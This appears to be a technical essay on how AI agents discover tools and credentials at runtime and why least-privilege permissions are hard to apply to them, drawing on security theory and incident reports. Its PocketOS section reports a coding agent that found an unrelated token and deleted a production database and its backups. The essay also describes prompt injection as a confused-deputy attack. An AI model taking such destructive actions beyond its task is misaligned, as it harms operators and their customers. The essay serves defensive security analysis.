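# How AI agents discover capabilities at runtime, and what this means for least-privilege permissions

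## Agents, tools and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. It acts through tools, which are operations it can call, such as searching the web, querying a database or running a command in a terminal. The software around the model, called the harness, provides the tools, carries out the calls and applies any rules the operator has set.

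The principle of least privilege is an old rule in computer security that a program should have only the rights its task needs. Applying it to an ordinary program is laborious but possible, since someone can read the program and list what it accesses. Applying it to agents is harder because they read help texts, list the available tools and try things out while they work, and so find actions that their designers never wrote down.

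### One task through the loop

Suppose a developer gives an agent a harmless job, such as summarising the open issues of a code repository (the bug reports and requests people have filed about the software). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex would handle such a request. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, the definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user, the current working directory, and finally the developer's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it would request a list of the open issues. The harness makes the call, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer prompt.

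The model's next step depends on the results it gets back. If one issue depends on another, the model may request that one too so that the summary makes sense. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same example to show an agent usefully adjusting its own task. If the list is incomplete, the model may look for a way to get the rest. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers a single request. Nobody wrote the sequence down beforehand, because the developer typed only one sentence and the harness contains no procedure for summarising issues.

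The model only produces text, and other software turns that text into actions, so permissions can be checked at several points. The earliest is the list of tools. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, explains that a rule denying a whole tool removes it from the model's context, so the model never sees it. The harness can also check each call when the model makes it. Claude Code checks the user's deny rules first, then the rules that ask the user, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. Because the harness enforces these rules, a prompt telling the agent to leave a folder alone affects what the model tries but not what the harness permits. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that permission should be decided at each call, because whoever grants broad permission at the start cannot anticipate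 the calls that follow.

A call that the harness allows may still run in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit which files, processes and networks a program can reach. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's permission settings determine whether the agent asks before it acts, and the sandbox limits what the action can reach once it runs. If the agent writes a script to sort the issues and runs it in a sandbox without network access, the script should be unable to send them anywhere, whatever code it contains.

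The service that receives the request, in this case the site that hosts the repository, makes the last check. It requires a credential, such as a password, key or token, to prove that the request is allowed. Many credentials have a scope, a written limit on what they may be used for. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for personal access tokens* lists the permissions needed for each call. To list the requests that members of an organisation have made for access to its resources, a token needs read permission for those requests. To list the issues assigned to its own user, a GitHub token needs no special permission. For the summary, a token that can read one repository's issues would be enough. The service's check works even if the harness's own checks are lax, but a valid token shows only where a request comes from and what the token covers, not whether the developer wanted this particular call.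 Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request.

### Narrow and open-ended tools

The value of these checks depends heavily on the tool. Bolin prints part of the tool list that Codex sends to the model, which includes a weather tool and the shell, a command line. The weather tool takes a latitude and a longitude, and a reader can tell fairly well from its definition what a call will do, although its name refers to a forecast and its description to weather alerts for a US state. The shell runs whatever command it is given, so the effect of a call depends on the command.

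A narrow tool for the issue task would take a repository's name and return its open issues, so allowing the tool would allow only that effect. Permission to use a shell does not specify which effects are allowed, because a command's effect depends on the machine's programs, files and network access. Rules about the text of commands offer only limited protection. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of a command that the model usually produces and is not a security boundary around the underlying program. It directs users to the sandbox for limits that do not depend on a command's wording.

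A tool with typed parameters can still be broad. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that agents use to list and call tools, includes an example database tool with two text parameters, a region and a query. The query parameter accepts any query in the database's language. The tool's definition resembles that of the weather tool, but the range of actions it allows is much closer to the shell's.

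Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented MCP as a replacement for the separate connections developers had to build for each data source. A program called a server offers tools. The agent's side requests a list that gives each tool's name, description and schema of expected inputs, and later calls a tool by sending its name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which covers the July 2026 version, describes tools as "model-controlled", so the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the situation. The specification requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, but only recommends that a human should be able to refuse a call. The list of tools may change, so an inventory from last month can be out of date.

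The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is widely used. Its main development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

Protection can differ between tools within the same agent. The sandbox in Codex covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Other agents have less protection. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined agents such as OpenClaw that people install on their own machines, and found that these run with the full privileges of whoever launches them, including access to stored passwords and keys. Such an agent has wide permission, meaning the operations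 it may perform directly, and even wider authority, meaning everything it can bring about, including through other programs.

### Least privilege as Saltzer and Schroeder put it

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975, reproduced in part in Levchenko's *Principles*, 2017). The sixth is least privilege: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than deliberate attacks. They added that having fewer privileged programs reduces unintended interactions between them and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

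Two companion principles to least privilege matter for agents. One, which Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults, is to deny access unless stated conditions allow it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. When a designer forgets to grant a permission, the program stops working and somebody complains, but a forgotten prohibition breaks nothing, so the gap can stay open for years.

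The other is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Claude Code offers a shortcut of this kind. A user who approves a command can choose not to be asked again, and the harness then saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same repository. People understandably want this when a request involves hundreds of calls, but the saved rule also applies to tasks the user had not thought of when approving the command.

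### The confused deputy

A program can hold only the authority it needs and still use it for the wrong purpose. The classic example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The company had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language, and stored them in a file in a system directory called SYSX. To allow this, staff gave the compiler a licence to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence for the directory,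 the operating system let it write to the file, and the billing information was lost. Course slides from Purdue University describe the user as malicious. Hardy's own account gives no motive, and the same request would have destroyed the billing information whatever the user intended.

Hardy's discussion of blame is the part that has lasted. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone added the licence, and to discover the error, anyone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The underlying fault was that the compiler had some authority from the user and some from the company, but no way to indicate which it was using when it opened a file.

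A tighter licence would have helped, but only partly. If the statistics file had been the only file in SYSX that the compiler could write to, users could not have overwritten the billing records this way. But the compiler did need to write to the statistics file, so a user could still have destroyed it by naming it as the destination. Tymshare first let programs choose which of their two authorities to use, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which in operating systems are unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler would use its own ticket only for the statistics file.

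The agent that summarises issues is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the developer's token and reads text that strangers wrote. If an issue contains a sentence phrased as an order and the model follows it, the stranger who wrote it has used the developer's authority without holding the token. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an outside source as an instruction. The text can also arrive in a web page, an email or even the description of a tool. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy.

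The problem is harder for agents than for the compiler. The compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so its programmers could have marked which was which. A model receives the developer's request and the stranger's issue in one prompt. Harnesses label the parts by source, and developers train models to give some sources more weight, but this only makes a model less likely to follow instructions from the wrong source. Training models to ignore every suggestion they find would also stop them from doing useful things, such as following a reference from one issue to a second, as the agent did earlier. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish that case from obeying the stranger's issue by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have poor means of judging where text came from.

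### Programs whose behaviour nobody fixed in advance

Giving a program the least set of privileges requires knowing which privileges it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues use an Android app, which generally has one purpose, to show how this works for conventional software. The developer selects permissions from a list, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can read the code to find out whether the app needs them all. With an agent, they write, "there is no fixed program to analyze". The model in effect composes a new program for each request made in ordinary language.

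Their worked example shows how quickly the right set of permissions can change. A user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it should have access to nothing else in the user's session. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now only needs to read the issue, so it should lose permission to comment. The harness could clear the agent's memory and work out the permissions again, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. Or it could keep the memory and adjust the permissions, but then the text of the issue, which anybody may have written, is still in the prompt and can influence the adjustment.

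Saltzer and Schroeder made a related assumption when they argued for simple designs. They wrote that unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use because normal use doesn't usually include attempts to exercise them. This assumption fits agents poorly. The MCP specification recommends passing a tool's error messages back to the model so that it can correct itself and retry, which is sensible because an agent that stopped at the first error would be of little use. But a model that retries with different inputs or a different tool may find an unwanted access path while doing legitimate work.

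The principle of least privilege still applies to agents. Its 1975 wording covers users as well as programs, and users have always chosen their actions as they went along. But the usual way to find the least set of privileges for a program is to read its code before it runs, which depends on the program's behaviour being fixed. An agent chooses its actions much as a user does, but an employer cannot hold it to account as it would a person, and it runs with whatever rights someone configured before the task was known. If an agent learns what it can do only while working, and some of those capabilities appear on no list, it is unclear whether anyone can still specify the least set of privileges for its task and build a system that holds the agent to it.

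## Declared tools, permissions and what an agent can bring about

Limiting an agent to the privileges its task needs first requires deciding what counts as a privilege. The word "capability" is little help because people use it for what a tool is documented to do, what a token allows and what a model is skilled enough to do. In operating systems, it also means the unforgeable ticket that Hardy recommended. Four narrower terms avoid this ambiguity: affordance, declared capability, permission and authority.

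### Affordances

The psychologist J. J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. Stairs afford climbing to a creature with long enough legs. Norman explains in *Affordance, Conventions, and Design* (1999) that an affordance in Gibson's sense is a relationship between an actor and the world, and that it exists whether or not anyone sees, knows about or wants it. In *Technology Affordances* (1991), Gaver gives the example of a pit hidden under brush, which still affords falling. He also notes that a cat door affords passage to a cat but not to him.

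An affordance is an action that the environment makes possible for a particular AI agent, even if nobody has declared it and no agent has tried it. For example, a database that accepts any query makes intricate queries possible only for models that can write them.

Gaver distinguishes an affordance from the information about it. He calls an affordance perceptible when something indicates it, and hidden when nothing does and people have to infer it from other evidence. He calls it false when something indicates an action that is not available, as a handle does on a locked door. For an agent, a listed tool that works as described is a perceptible affordance, and a tool still listed after its server has stopped accepting calls is a false one.

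An undeclared action comes closest to Gaver's hidden affordance, but the fit is imperfect because Gaver was thinking of a person looking at an object. An agent's environment has at least two observers, the designer who wrote the tool list and the agent that reads the files. An action hidden from the designer may be visible to the agent.

Gaver also describes how acting on one affordance can reveal the next. A person sees that a door handle can be gripped, feels on gripping it that it turns, and then finds out by pulling whether the door opens. Similarly, an agent that lists a folder may find a configuration file, and reading that file may give it the address of a service that nobody mentioned in the task.

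Norman wrote his article partly because it irritated him when designers said they had "added an affordance" by drawing a button. Users of an ordinary computer can already click anywhere on the screen, and the button only shows them where a click is useful. Similarly, if an agent has a shell, leaving a file-deletion tool off its tool list changes what the model reads, but the agent can still delete files through the shell. Norman also distinguishes physical constraints, which make an action impossible, from logical and cultural ones, which people can ignore. A prompt instruction to stay away from production data is a convention, while a working network block is close to a physical constraint.

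### Permission and authority

A declared capability is what an agent can do according to its designers or a tool's documentation. It may be wider or narrower than what the system allows, because a description is only text that somebody has to keep accurate.

Mark Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) distinguishes permission (what a program may do directly) from authority (everything it can bring about, including through other programs). The distinction adapts an idea from earlier work by Bishop and Snyder. Miller's example is the password file on a Unix computer. Alice has permission to write to the file and Bob does not. But Bob may talk to Alice, and she writes whatever he asks into the file, so he has authority to write to it. An administrator who inspected the file's permissions would find only Alice's name, and would also have to know how Alice behaves to learn that Bob can change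 the file.

Miller found it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle meant least permission or least authority, and thought the difference was enormous. He preferred least authority because authority determines the damage a program can do. He noted that the authority a program needs changes while it runs, so a list fixed at launch will tend to be too broad.

How much authority a program needs depends partly on how people tell it what to work on. Miller compares two Unix programs that can copy a file. The program cp receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. With cat, the user's command line opens the two files and hands over access to just those, so cat needs only the right to read one and write the other. (Under ordinary Unix, both programs run with all the user's authority anyway.) An agent that gets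 a path or an identifier as text, along with a credential that covers many objects, is in the same position as cp.

### A counted example

Suppose a company asks an agent to correct a wrong date on one page of its website and get the corrected page published. The agent works in a folder containing nine web pages and a build file, which lists commands. The harness provides one tool that reads any file in the folder and another that overwrites any file in it. Whenever a file changes, a build service runs the commands in the build file with the service's own credentials. The build file currently contains one command, which publishes the site. But the credentials would let the service do six things: publish the site, take it down, read the customer list, overwrite the customer list, email the customers, and read the key the company uses to sign its software.

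Each pairing of an operation with an object counts as one effect. The system directly permits the agent 20 effects, since it can use two tools on each of ten files. The build service can produce six more, none of which the agent has permission to perform itself. But the agent may overwrite the build file, and the service runs whatever that file contains, so the agent's authority covers all 26 effects. The task needs three of them: reading the page, overwriting the page and publishing the site. At each level, the effects that the task does not need are excess privilege.

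| Level | Available | Needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Permissions | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Authority | 26 | 3 | 23 |

A reviewer who read only the tool list would find nothing to remove, but checking the permissions would reveal 18 unnecessary ones that look much alike. Seventeen of them let the agent read the other files or overwrite other web pages. The remaining one lets it overwrite the build file, and through that do anything the build service can do.

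If the company removes that single permission, the agent has 19 permissions, 17 of them unnecessary. The service still publishes the site when a page changes but does nothing else at the agent's prompting, so the agent's authority falls by six effects to 20, of which 17 are excess. The company could instead leave the agent's permissions unchanged and limit the service's credentials to publishing. Excess authority would then fall from 23 to 18, but an audit of the agent's own permissions would not show the improvement, because excess permission would stay at 18.

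These counts show where an agent has excess privilege, but they don't measure danger. They weigh reading a harmless page the same as overwriting the customer list, and dividing the operations more finely would change the totals. For an agent with a shell, nobody could list the equivalent of the 20. The counts also stay the same whether or not the agent opens the build file and learns that the service exists. Discovery makes the agent more likely to cause an effect that was already within its authority.

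### Discoveries, vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and skills

In the website example, the file tool and the service both work as designed. The tool overwrites files, as described, and the service runs the build file. A software vulnerability, by contrast, is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's rules forbid, such as a bug that lets a tool write outside the folder it should be confined to. In a misconfiguration, the software works correctly, but someone has left a setting that doesn't match what they wanted, for example access to the customer list that an old project needed.

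A new skill belongs to the model and carries over to other environments, while a discovered affordance does not. If a newer model can write a database query that the older one could not, it has gained a skill without any change in permissions.

The labels can overlap, since an agent may discover a vulnerability, but they are worth separating because they call for different responses. Engineers patch a vulnerability and correct a setting. A new skill is a reason to review permissions that used to seem harmless. A discovered affordance may need no repair, but somebody has to decide whether the agent should have it.

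An attack on the cloud hosting company Railway in October 2026 involved two of these problems in succession. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outside attacker used a previously unknown vulnerability to partly escape the isolation around a customer's build and read files on the machine that ran it, including a credential that Railway meant only for completing builds. But an internal system that scheduled build tasks accepted this credential as coming from a trusted client, so the attacker could read records of other builds, including some of the secrets passed to them.

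The escape broke a rule that the software was supposed to enforce, whereas the scheduling system broke no rule when it admitted a valid credential. It accepted more than Railway's engineers had intended, which Cooper and colleagues attribute to the system's architecture. Engineers fixed the escape in the code, then replaced the credential and restricted which services the build servers could reach. Through these openings and several later ones, the attacker obtained secrets from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000.

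### The PocketOS deletion

Six months earlier, Railway was the host in an incident that involved no attacker. PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle assignments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces a report that gives "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th, and Crane places the deletion one day after an announcement of 23 April.

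The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, and found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage. The agent used it to delete a volume that held production data. According to Crane, the deletion took one request and nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation.

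Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too. The latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters where staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

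PocketOS apparently recovered its data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the customer was running again "with all their data". Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, even if a customer hasn't set up backups, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's web dashboard. PocketOS still lost the use of three months of data for some days, and a good deal of work. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* adds that the two companies then worked together on improving Railway's tools.

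The clearest failure was in permissions. The token was meant for changing domains, but it allowed every operation in the account. Crane and Railway disagree about why. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes at all. Abdelwahab answered that a customer could limit a token to an account, a workspace or a single project, and that a separate route for outside applications offered finer permissions. This token had the widest scope, and he conceded that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* largely reconciles the two accounts. A project token works in only one environment but can do anything there, so a token made for changing domain settings in production could still delete production storage. Customers could limit where Railway's ordinary tokens worked but not which operations they allowed, so even a careful customer could not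 have made a token that handled only production domains.

Railway's documentation accurately stated that the request permanently deletes a volume and all its data. A Railway employee quoted that sentence in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume another customer lost on 13 April, and explained that the 48-hour recovery period in the documentation covered only deletions made through the dashboard. But by Crane's account, Railway had not made clear that a token created for domains could be used to make the deletion request. A person creating a token for another purpose had no reason to look up what that request did.

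Nobody had given the agent the token, but the agent could read a file that contained it, and a token of this kind works for anyone who has read it. Miller makes the general point that access to data is limited by knowledge, so anyone who works out a private key has the key. The agent therefore had the authority to delete production storage as soon as the token was in a file it could read. A list of its tools would have shown only that it could read files and run commands.

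To Crane, the token's power to delete storage was a hidden affordance, and the agent discovered it. The agent also seems to have acted on a false affordance. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. This explanation is weak evidence, because the model composed it afterwards and it may not reflect what produced the action, but it fits the events. The identifier specified the volume, the token gave the agent the right to delete it, and nothing connected that right to the task in staging. Hardy's compiler had the same problem with its two authorities.

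PocketOS had also relied on written rules. The rule the model quoted back forbade destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them, but it did not mention storage. A better-worded rule would still have been a convention in Norman's sense, and Crane concluded that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

Railway's main change reduced a token's authority but left its permissions unchanged. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested by a program, as it already did for those requested in the dashboard, and it also delays deleting the backups. A token with the same scope can still request a deletion, but the customer can undo it if somebody notices within two days. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum, one reply confirmed the grace period and another wished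 for scoped keys, which would have restricted the permission itself.

### What the undecidability result rules out

An engineer who had drawn PocketOS's agent, the file, the token and the storage in one diagram would have seen the danger. Ideally a program would do this check automatically, but Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine for every system whether a right can spread to someone who should not have it.

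Their model represents permissions as a table called the access matrix. Each row belongs to a subject, such as a running program, and each column to an object, such as a file. The cell where a row and column meet lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects count as objects too, so they also have columns. The system has a fixed set of commands that change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then performs a few basic steps, each of which enters or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read the file.

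A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Owners share files on purpose, so many leaks in this technical sense are harmless, and Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe.

The proof uses Turing machines, which are mathematical models of computers that read and write one symbol at a time as they move along an unlimited tape. Harrison and colleagues show how to build a protection system that imitates any such machine. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the squares in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is currently there, the machine's internal state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes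 some rights and enters others. When the machine moves past the last square used so far, a command creates a new subject. One particular right enters the table only if the machine reaches its final state. A program that could always determine whether this right leaks could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which has been known since the 1930s to be impossible.

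The proof needs an unlimited supply of new subjects. If the system has no commands for creating anything, a program can always find the answer, but Harrison and colleagues show that the problem is complete for polynomial space, which probably means exponential running time in the worst case. The question is also decidable when each command performs only one basic step. The shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right then has at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands before the one that leaks it, where *g* is the number of kinds of rights and *s* and *o* are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start. With three kinds of rights, two subjects and five objects, the limit is 55, so a program can search all the possibilities. Harrison and colleagues did not think such systems realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps.

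Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, got a much better result for take-grant, a model with fixed commands. The model represents a system as a graph, with arrows for the rights one node has over another. A subject with the take right over a node may copy any right that node has, and a subject with the grant right over a node may give it any right the subject has. Subjects may also create nodes and give up rights. Deciding whether a right can spread takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create any number of nodes.

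The answer can be hard to see from the arrows. Suppose a build service has the take right over an agent, and the agent has no rights over the service. The agent can still obtain one of the service's rights if it creates a folder over which it has both take and grant. The service takes the grant right over the folder from the agent and uses it to give the folder one of its own rights, which the agent then takes from the folder. In practice, the service has left a token in a shared folder. This works only if the service cooperates, and the analysis assumes the worst case, in which every subject does. The analysis is fast because the model is inflexible. A subject with the grant right can pass on any right it has, so an administrator cannot write a rule that lets a program pass on the right to read but not the right to delete.

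None of these results depends on language models. Harrison and colleagues allow commands to run in any order, so their analysis already covers a program whose next step nobody can predict. Their theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible arrangement, so anyone who builds a checker has to restrict the systems it accepts or let it sometimes answer "don't know". They state explicitly that one can still decide the question for individual systems and for whole classes of them, and Miller complains that people often misread the result as saying that nobody ever can. An agent with a few fixed credentials and no means of issuing more is fairly easy to analyse. Arrangements in which agents create other agents and pass rights on to them have more of the features that make the general problem hard.

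The theorem also concerns only permissions. Even a proof that no right can leak would not have covered Bob's case, because he changes the password file through Alice without ever getting permission to write to it. Miller considers it impractical to compute Bob's exact authority, since it depends on what every program involved will do. But an upper bound is often enough, because the agent cannot cause any effect outside it. The simplest bound comes from following every permitted connection and assuming that each program might do anything its permissions allow. In the website example, after the company has protected the build file, this gives 25 effects, 19 from the agent's permissions and all six from the service's, because the service still reads pages that the agent can edit. An analyst who also takes into account that the service runs only the commands in the build file gets 20. Miller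 favours tighter bounds like this one, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions for them.

The tighter bound requires knowing how the build service behaves, but nothing about the model, which the analyst can assume will try anything. Both bounds depend on a complete list of who can reach what. For PocketOS, that list would have had to include a token in an unrelated file and the token's ability to delete storage. According to Crane, nobody at the company knew the token could do that.

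## How agents find out at runtime what they can do

The PocketOS agent found its token by reading a file, as coding agents routinely do. Agents learn most of what they can do in similarly ordinary ways, by reading help texts, asking servers for lists of tools, loading instructions from files and making calls that fail. Designers generally encourage this, because an agent that had only the information in its prompt would often get stuck.

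An agent can find capabilities that its designers did not plan for it to use. In a hypothetical example, a company gives an agent a shell and a command called `ticket`, which works on the company's queue of customer requests. The designers intend the agent to read requests with `show` and answer them with `reply`, and the prompt mentions only these two subcommands. The agent opens the command's help text to check the format of a reply and finds twelve subcommands: `show`, `reply`, `search`, `assign`, `tag`, `forward`, `merge`, `close`, `reopen`, `export`, `import` and `delete`.

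The declared capability is two subcommands, but the credential behind the command determines how many the agent has permission to use. If the company reused a support worker's credential, the agent may have permission to use all twelve. As in the website example, discovery adds no permissions, but it makes the agent more likely to use the other ten. The company might welcome the agent using `search`, which could turn up a colleague's fix for the same fault, but probably wouldn't want it using `delete`.

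The proportions are similar with real tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub's MCP server with one of GitHub's older, broader access tokens. The token gives the agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, and access to every repository its user can reach. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues.

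### Help texts and manuals

Help texts suit language models partly because the models saw many of them in training. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a harness to offer operations to a model. With MCP, every request includes a description of every operation. With a command line, the harness describes little more than a shell, and the model relies on what it learned about common programs in training. On this view, a new program is "just another Unix command", and the model reads its help text when needed.

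In their experiment, agents did the same six-step job in a GitHub repository, using seven harnesses and five models. Two of the harnesses had no MCP support, and agents in them finished every run using only the command line. In the other five, using MCP cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as using commands, so no single figure describes the cost of a tool list.

The side finding that agents often ignored their assigned interface matters more for permissions. Agents had a list of 44 suitable MCP tools, but to make them use those tools, the researchers had to point the shell at an empty configuration folder so that GitHub's own command-line program had no credential and visibly failed.

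Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, isolated the effect of how actions are presented to a model. They gave six models the same actions in simulated household, shopping and science tasks, once as MCP tools and once as typed commands. The same software carried out both versions, so an inventory of permissions would have been identical for each. In 94.3% of 2,004 paired runs, the agent's actions or their results differed at some point between the two versions. Some of that may be chance, since a model can choose differently when it repeats a task, but the scores also differed widely. On the household tasks, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored 20.1 with MCP tools and 56.7 with commands. On the shopping tasks, it scored higher with MCP tools, at 64.4 compared with 59.5.

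### Tool lists, tool search and skill files

The most direct way for an agent to discover tools is to ask an MCP server, which returns everything it offers with descriptions. But the list can be long, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. Developers measure context in tokens, which are short chunks of text unrelated to access tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example of five common services whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. The harness sends the list again with each request, so a job with twenty exchanges would involve 1.1 million tokens of tool descriptions, although caching makes the repeats cheaper.

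Long lists also lead to mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets markedly worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

The usual remedy is progressive disclosure, in which the harness first shows the model a short index or a search function and supplies a full description only when the model requests it. In Anthropic's version, the developer submits every tool definition but marks most of them as deferred. The model starts with the search tool and the few tools that were not deferred. To find another tool, it sends a phrase or a text pattern, which the service compares with the names, descriptions and parameters of the deferred tools. The service then adds the full definitions of the three to five best matches to the conversation. In one of Anthropic's examples, this cut the number of tokens loaded at the start from about 77,000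 to 8,700.

Tool search also made models more accurate when they worked with large tool libraries. Accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5, which means that search removed between 40% and 50% of the errors in both cases. These figures come from Anthropic's internal tests of November 2025, on models that it has since replaced.

The tools an agent finds by searching depend on how it words the search and how the search engine works, so two agents with the same permissions and the same task may find different tools. *HumanMCP* (2026), a collection of realistic queries for 2,800 tools, found that models built for efficiency did steadily worse as the number of tools grew, and that above 2,000 tools, searching by meaning clearly beat searching by keyword.

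Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a variant that needs no search function. The harness presents each tool as a small code file. The agent lists the folders, opens the files it needs and writes a program that calls the tools. In one example, this cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000. The program can also filter the results, so that only five rows of a 10,000-row spreadsheet reach the model. But to save these tokens, the designer has let an agent that had only narrow tools run code, which gives it something much closer to a shell. Anthropic warns that this requires sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring that direct tool calls do not need.

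Skill files apply the same idea to procedures. A skill is a package containing a short description, written instructions and often some scripts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SkillScope* that an agent picks a skill by its description, then loads the instructions, and finally runs the scripts. They collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unusable entries. If an agent already has a shell, a skill may add nothing to its permissions, but it gives the agent a procedure that its designers may never have read.

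None of these designs removes a permission. Unlike a deny rule, deferring a tool only hides it until a search finds it. Some designs make permissions harder to control. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a benchmark with more than 18,000 tools, the agent has one function for finding tools and another for calling the tools it finds. A harness rule that allows the second function by name allows every tool that function can call, unless the gateway applies its own rules. In Anthropic's tool search, the model calls each tool by its own name, so the harness can still apply a separate rule to each.

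### Learning from errors and by trial

Sometimes the documentation is missing or wrong, and the agent has to learn by trial and error. *Learning API Functionality from In-Context Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents* (2025) gives a simple example from a simulated office. An agent called the email-reply function too early and received the message "Email not found." It could then use the failed call as one of its examples for learning how the function works.

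In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can work out what functions do from the results of calling them. They took simple functions, such as one that fetches the weather, gave them meaningless names and removed their documentation. After an agent attempted a task with these functions, a second model read the record of calls, results and errors and wrote a description of each function. The agent then tried again with the new descriptions. This cycle repeated until the second model made no further changes to the descriptions.

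When agents had a description of each function but no information about its parameters, they solved nothing at first because they kept calling the functions without arguments. After the rewriting, accuracy reached 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the original documentation. With no descriptions at all, GPT-5 reached 0.80, while an earlier method that tried out each tool separately reached 0.44. GPT-5 needed only about three and a half rounds on average without descriptions, even though this was the hardest version.

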